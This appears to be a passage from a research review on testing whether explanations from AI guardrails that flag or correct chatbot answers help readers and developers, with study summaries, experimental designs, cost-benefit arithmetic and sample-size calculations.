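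### Removal explanations on Reddit

The closest large body of field evidence is about posts written by people. On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators and bots remove posts that break a community's rules, and sometimes tell the poster why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million posts using regression models that adjusted for other recorded differences. Explanations were associated with lower odds of the poster having another post removed later. This association was not significantly stronger for explanations from human moderators than for those from bots.

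The study can't establish that the explanations caused the improvement, because moderators chose which removals to explain. Suppose a community has 100 careless newcomers, 10% of whom will have another post removed, and 100 spammers, 60% of whom will. Moderators explain the removal to 80 of the newcomers and 20 of the spammers. Even if explanations have no effect, 20% of the people who received one will have another post removed, compared with 50% of those who didn't. A regression can correct for this if the data identify the spammers, but it can't adjust for a moderator's unrecorded impression that someone meant well. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules, which would help people avoid further mistakes even without explanations.

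Later work looked at people whose own posts had not been removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) analysed 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities over 13 months, comparing users who had seen an explanation of why someone else's post was removed with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen one went on to post and interact more. Matching similar users makes the comparison fairer, but it can't rule out that people who come across explanations were already getting more involved in the community.

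A separate survey, *"Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), asked 907 Reddit users about a removed post. Of these, 37% didn't understand why the moderators had removed it, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. This supports the idea that unexplained removals confuse many people, but it doesn't show how many would have accepted the decision if they had known the reason, since some may have understood the rule and disagreed with it.

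A Reddit user who is told why a post was removed can follow the rule next time, but a chatbot user who is told why an answer about when a band formed was flagged can't stop the model from inventing another year. The Reddit evidence applies more closely to flagged requests, which users write and can reword. Even there, fewer later flags could mean that users had learned either the rule or how to get past the check. The result for bots is perhaps the most relevant to guardrails, because it suggests that an automated message can do as well as a moderator's when the recipient mainly needs to know which rule they broke.

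## Comparisons that would show whether explanation adds value

None of the studies described so far compared explained with unexplained corrections, for readers or for developers, but both experiments are feasible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should test a system on the task it serves. If it is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the best test is to have doctors make diagnoses with it. Explanation F1 and the word-removal tests are inexpensive because they involve no people. But according to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), tests of that kind make it difficult to claim that an explanation is either understandable or faithful. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) points out that tests with real tasks and real users have been rare.

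Readers and developers need separate experiments because readers must decide what to believe or do after reading an answer, while developers must find the cause of a fault and stop it from recurring.

### Separating the explanation from the correction

The basic experiment independently varies whether the guardrail corrects the answer and whether it explains the flag. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of the four resulting versions of each answer. If an explanation helps people with uncorrected answers but not with corrected ones, correction makes the explanation redundant.

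When a guardrail explains a correction, however, the reader learns that it changed the answer, has more text to read, and gets a reason. Two more versions separate these three effects, as the "Highwire" question shows.

| Version | Year shown | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1988 | None |
| Explained only | 1988 | "The source gives a different year for this group." |
| Silently corrected | 1962 | None |
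| Corrected, with a notice | 1962 | "We edited this answer." |
| Corrected, with irrelevant text | 1962 | "We edited this answer. The song in question appears on a live album." |
| Corrected and explained | 1962 | "We edited this answer. The source gives a different year for this group." |

Comparing the notice with the silent correction shows the effect of knowing about the edit. Adding irrelevant text to the notice shows the effect of a longer message, and replacing that text with the reason shows the effect of the reason's content. The reason omits the correct year, 1962, so that nobody can copy it.

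Every version with a notice needs the same button for restoring the original wording. Without it, readers can't undo a bad edit they notice, and researchers can't count how often they would. The silent version can't have the button, because it would reveal the edit. The measured effect of the notice therefore includes the effect of being able to undo the edit.

Participants in the silent group should receive only silent corrections, because a single notice would probably make them suspect edits elsewhere. Participants who are shown notices may not read them. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people using AI agents, cites research showing that users frequently disregard static notices. It compared a passive notice with a persistent reminder and with an alert that stopped the user's work until they acknowledged it. Researchers testing a guardrail should ask participants afterwards whether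 they saw the notice. If most didn't, a finding of no effect would reflect the design of the screen.

### Why the test needs an empty explanation

A chess experiment shows that an explanation with no content can easily look useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had a computer assistant recommend a better move whenever a participant made a mistake during practice. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

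People scored higher when they solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves. During practice, people given empty explanations scored significantly higher than people given none. On later puzzles without the assistant, the average score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after empty ones. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that useful explanations were better than none. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which could have shifted the averages if the explanations affected who finished. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the groups, so a satisfaction survey alone wouldn't have shown the difference in learning.

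Empty explanations can also change how people see a decision. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a content moderation study by Lee and colleagues in which such explanations made people perceive less bias when human moderators removed content, but not when AI did.

An irrelevant sentence and an empty one, such as "This change makes the answer more accurate", are slightly different controls. A reader who notices that the irrelevant sentence has nothing to do with the edit may start to distrust the guardrail, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. The empty sentence avoids that problem, but it may reassure people. Researchers could use both if the budget allows.

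The same controls work when the recipient is a model. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. If it predicts a violation, it blocks the action and sends the prediction back so the agent can choose another. With Qwen3.5-27B and normal feedback, the agent scored 85.1 out of 100 for keeping to safety limits and 82.4 for completing its tasks. With irrelevant content in the feedback, the safety score rose by 3.46 points, but the completion score fell by 10.49.

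The fall in completion suggests that the agent needed the content of the feedback to find an acceptable way of finishing the task. Measuring safety alone would have made that content look useless. But the software altered each prediction before the guardrail decided whether to block the action, so some alterations could have changed the verdicts as well as the messages. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score dropped to 13.7. An experiment on explanations should keep the verdicts fixed and change only the message.

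### Including false flags that the researchers know about

Some of the corrections in the experiment have to be wrong, and the researchers have to know which ones. If every correction were right, participants would do best to accept all of them, and an explanation that persuades people to accept anything would look excellent.

They should also report the results for right and wrong corrections separately, because opposite effects can cancel out. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants predicted how an AI system would classify images. Explanations brought their predictions closer to the system's answers by 0.14 when the system was wrong, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When it was right, the effect was 0.17 lower, or about −0.03. For a system that was right 80% of the time, the average effect would be

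0.2 × 0.14 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.004

An average of 0.004 would look like no effect, even though the explanations helped people anticipate the system's mistakes. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports a similar problem. The correctness of the AI's answer affected people's performance and the time they took more than the type of explanation did, and some effects of the explanations appeared only after the researchers accounted for correctness.

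The false flags and the reasons given for them should come from a real guardrail, because bad reasons invented by a researcher may be easier to recognize as wrong. Experts also need to recheck the labels, because the original annotators of RAGTruth missed many hallucinations.

The results also depend on which answers participants see. Palod and colleagues gave every participant the same four problems and four more drawn at random from a larger set. No group got harder shared problems, so difficulty can't explain differences between groups on them, and the random problems make the result less dependent on a small selection. Half the AI's answers were wrong, which is efficient for studying mistakes but may make people more suspicious than they would be of a product that is usually right. A guardrail experiment could show the same answers with different shares of false flags, say 10% and 50%,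 to see whether the benefit of explanations depends on that share.

### What to measure for readers

The main measure should be whether people make the right decision after reading the answer. For a factual question, they could report what they now believe. For instructions, they could try to follow them in a simulated case, such as by changing a setting or choosing a dose. Paying a bonus for accuracy would give them a reason to care about getting it right.

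Researchers should measure both the share of false edits that readers undo and the share of correct edits that they undo. A reader who restored every original would undo all the false edits but would also bring back every hallucination that the guardrail had corrected. Researchers can't distinguish that reader from a careful one by counting how often people respond to an explanation. In one part of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, agents could choose whether to consult a prediction, and on the digital tasks they changed their planned action in about nine cases out of ten. Safety improved in at most a fifth of cases, although the researchers calculated the two shares from different totals.

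Time measurements should include reading the explanation, checking any source and deciding whether to restore the original. Prior knowledge also matters, because an average over experts and beginners could hide a real benefit for one of them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the solution to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. People who thought they could solve it given more time did better with the arguments (64.0%) than with no explanation (47.4%). These subgroups were small, and the people in them may have differed in other ways.

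Mulakkayala and colleagues call for a different human study, in which annotators would compare repaired answers for factual support, completeness, helpfulness and fluency without knowing how the system had repaired them. That would show which kind of correction people prefer and help researchers choose a good one to use when testing explanations, though the study wouldn't test explanations itself.

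### What to measure for developers

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a simple test for developers, which measures how well a programmer can fix code after reading an explanation. An experiment in *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) comes close to the test a guardrail would need. Participants had to identify why a simulated robot had failed and suggest a fix. The researchers gave different groups different kinds of explanation, and gave one group none.

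Researchers could plant a fault in a working chatbot, such as last year's returns page among its documents, and give developers a log of answers the guardrail flagged. One group would see only the labels, a second would also see the original and corrected text, and a third would see both texts and the reasons. The second group is essential because the edits alone might lead developers to the old returns page. Some of the planted faults should be in the guardrail itself, such as a rule that wrongly blocks questions about computer processes.

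The time a developer takes to find the cause of a mistake is the easiest result to measure, but it doesn't show whether the fix is good. Suppose a developer changes a rule, and the guardrail then wrongly flags 5 of 100 acceptable texts instead of 20, but misses 40 of 100 harmful texts instead of 10. The change would please anyone who had complained about false flags, but it would make the guardrail worse for most purposes. Researchers should test each changed rule on texts the developer hasn't seen and count both false flags and missed harmful texts.

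A task from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) would also show whether developers understand the guardrail. Researchers change one detail of an input and ask people whether the result would change. A developer could see a flagged prompt with "kill" replaced by "stop" and predict whether the guardrail would still flag it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation should lead to wrong predictions.

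Repeat faults take longer to measure, because the researchers would have to let the chatbot run for some weeks after the repair and count how often the same fault came back. They might also need to withdraw the explanations during that period. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial by Zhou and colleagues in which students received programming feedback from a language model, and almost all the benefits disappeared once the feedback stopped. If a company follows OpenAI's advice and turns reasons off in production, it needs to know whether developers can still diagnose faults without them. A fault the developer has removed at its source should stay fixed with or without explanations.

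### When an explanation is worth reading

If the experiment finds that explanations help readers undo bad edits, the case for showing one with every edit depends on how often the guardrail is wrong and how long the explanations take to read. The illustrative calculation below uses the claim checker's 1,035 correct flags and 1,549 false ones. Its other values are invented, and it assumes that the guardrail deletes every flagged claim.

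Let B be the value of removing an unsupported claim and C the cost of losing a supported one. With explanations, readers reverse a share r of the false edits, which is useful, and a share a of the right edits, which is harmful. Reading each of the 2,584 explanations costs t. Compared with silent deletion, where readers can't reverse anything,

gain = 1,549rC − 1,035aB − 2,584t

If losing a supported claim matters a third as much as removing an unsupported one (C = B/3), and readers reverse 60% of false edits and 10% of correct ones, restoring supported claims gains 309.8B and bringing back unsupported ones loses 103.5B. The net gain is 206.3B, or about 0.08B per explanation, so explaining every edit is worthwhile if t is below 0.08B. If removing an unsupported claim were worth a minute of the reader's time, each explanation could take just under five seconds, which is enough to read a sentence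 but not to open a source.

The result depends heavily on the share of flags that are false, f. With the same values, explaining breaks even when

t = (0.3f − 0.1)B

| False flags as a share of all flags | Highest reading cost that still pays |
|---|---|
| 67% (checker's threshold at 0.90) | 0.10B |
| 60% (threshold at 0.50) | 0.08B |
| 54% (threshold at 0.10) | 0.06B |
| 40% | 0.02B |
| 33% | 0 |
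| 20% | None: a loss of 0.04B per flag even if reading is free |

As false flags become rarer, readers have fewer bad edits to undo and are more likely to undo good ones by mistake. On these assumptions, explaining every edit does more harm than good when fewer than one flag in three is false. If a third of the checker's false flags were hallucinations that the annotators had missed, the limit on the burden of reading would fall from 0.08B to 0.02B.

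The other values matter just as much. If persuasive reasons led readers to reverse only 20% of false edits, the gain would vanish even if reading took no time. If readers reversed only 2% of right edits instead of 10%, explanations could be worthwhile with as few as one false flag in 11. In medicine, losing a correct warning could be as bad as leaving in a false one, which would make C equal to B and raise the limit to 0.32B. Readers would probably reverse fewer edits of both kinds as they learned that a guardrail was usually right, so researchers should measure r and a again for each guardrail.

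Silent deletion is also a weak baseline. If a notice without a reason leads readers to reverse 40% of false edits and 10% of correct ones, adding the reason raises the reversal rate for false edits by only 20 percentage points. The loss from the extra reading time would then have to be less than 0.04B per edit for the reason to be worth including.

### How many answers a test needs

Small benefits need large experiments. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, by one detector's count, a bare warning led a model to repair 29 of 450 answers, and a warning with marked words led it to repair 36. These rates are 6.4% and 8.0%. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If they give each message to a separate set of answers, the number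 of answers per message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two repair rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is about 4,300 answers per message, or 8,600 in all.

A paired design, which tries both messages on the same answers, may need far fewer. Some answers are easy to repair and some are nearly hopeless, whatever the message. Pairing removes this variation, because an answer that comes out the same under both messages tells researchers nothing about which is better. The usual test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the answers that one message repaired and the other didn't. If D is the share of such answers,

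n ≈ 7.85 × D / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number of answers a new test would need depends on how many answers both methods repaired, which the published RAGLens totals don't show. If the 36 repaired answers included all 29 that the bare warning repaired, the outcomes would differ for only 7 of the 450 answers, and a new test would need about 500 answers. If the two sets shared 20 answers, the outcomes would differ for 25, and the test would need about 1,800. With no overlap, it would need about 4,700, slightly more than each group in the unpaired design.

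Researchers should also repeat the test with several repairing models. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models revise drafts using software that reported every remaining error, such as the number of words to cut. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better first drafts don't fully explain the gap, because when Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. The feedback covered word counts and required phrases, which are easier to describe exactly than a hallucination. Still, if a reason doesn't help one model, that model may be unable to use it, and another might do much better.

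People may remember an answer they have already judged, so each version of an answer has to be shown to different people. Several judgments from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each participant judges 20 answers and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.05, then 4,000 judgments carry about as much information as 4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or roughly 2,050, independent ones. Showing that an explanation helps more with uncorrected answers than with corrected ones takes about four times as many participants as showing an average benefit of the same size, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four smaller groups.

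### Which results would justify which criterion

A separate score for explanations would be justified if readers made better decisions with the corrected and explained version than with the version containing irrelevant text, and if that benefit outweighed the time spent reading. For developers, it would be justified if explanations led to faster diagnosis or fewer repeat faults than a log of the edits alone. The benefit would have to hold when the experiment included false flags at a realistic rate.

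The explanation F1 score would also need testing. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI research, argues that researchers often optimise measures such as faithfulness without checking whether they relate to usefulness in practice. It recommends treating the value of such properties as a hypothesis to test for each task. A benchmark could rank several guardrails by explanation F1, then check whether people make better decisions with explanations from the higher-ranked ones. If they don't, explanations may still be worth having, but measuring people's decisions directly would be a better way to score them than explanation F1.

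Scoring only the final output would make sense if reasons added nothing to a silent correction or a log of edits. A statistically insignificant difference wouldn't show this, since a small experiment can miss a real benefit. Researchers should decide in advance what benefit would be too small to matter, perhaps two percentage points in correct decisions, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. They could also test reasons written by people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend as a baseline. If those helped and the guardrail's didn't, the guardrail would need to give better reasons. Explanations probably can't add much to the task if neither kind helped.

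If a notice without a reason worked as well as one with a full reason, and both worked better than a silent correction, a benchmark should check that the guardrail discloses its edits but needn't score its reasons. When the reason goes to a model that repairs the answer, scoring the final output is enough whatever the comparison shows, because the reason's only use there is to improve the repair.

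Explanation on request would be the best choice if reasons helped mainly with false edits and readers could tell when to ask for one. Testing this requires another version of the corrected answer, with a notice and a "Why?" button. In the illustration above, suppose readers open the reason for half of the false edits and a fifth of the right ones, then reverse the same shares of those edits as before. If reading each reason subtracts 0.1B, explaining every edit loses 52B in total, while explaining on request gains 36B. But if readers open reasons at random, the ratio of unhelpful to helpful reasons they read stays about the same, so explanations still produce a net gain only if reading each one subtracts less than 0.08B. Whether readers click more often when the guardrail is wrong therefore matters more than how often they click overall.
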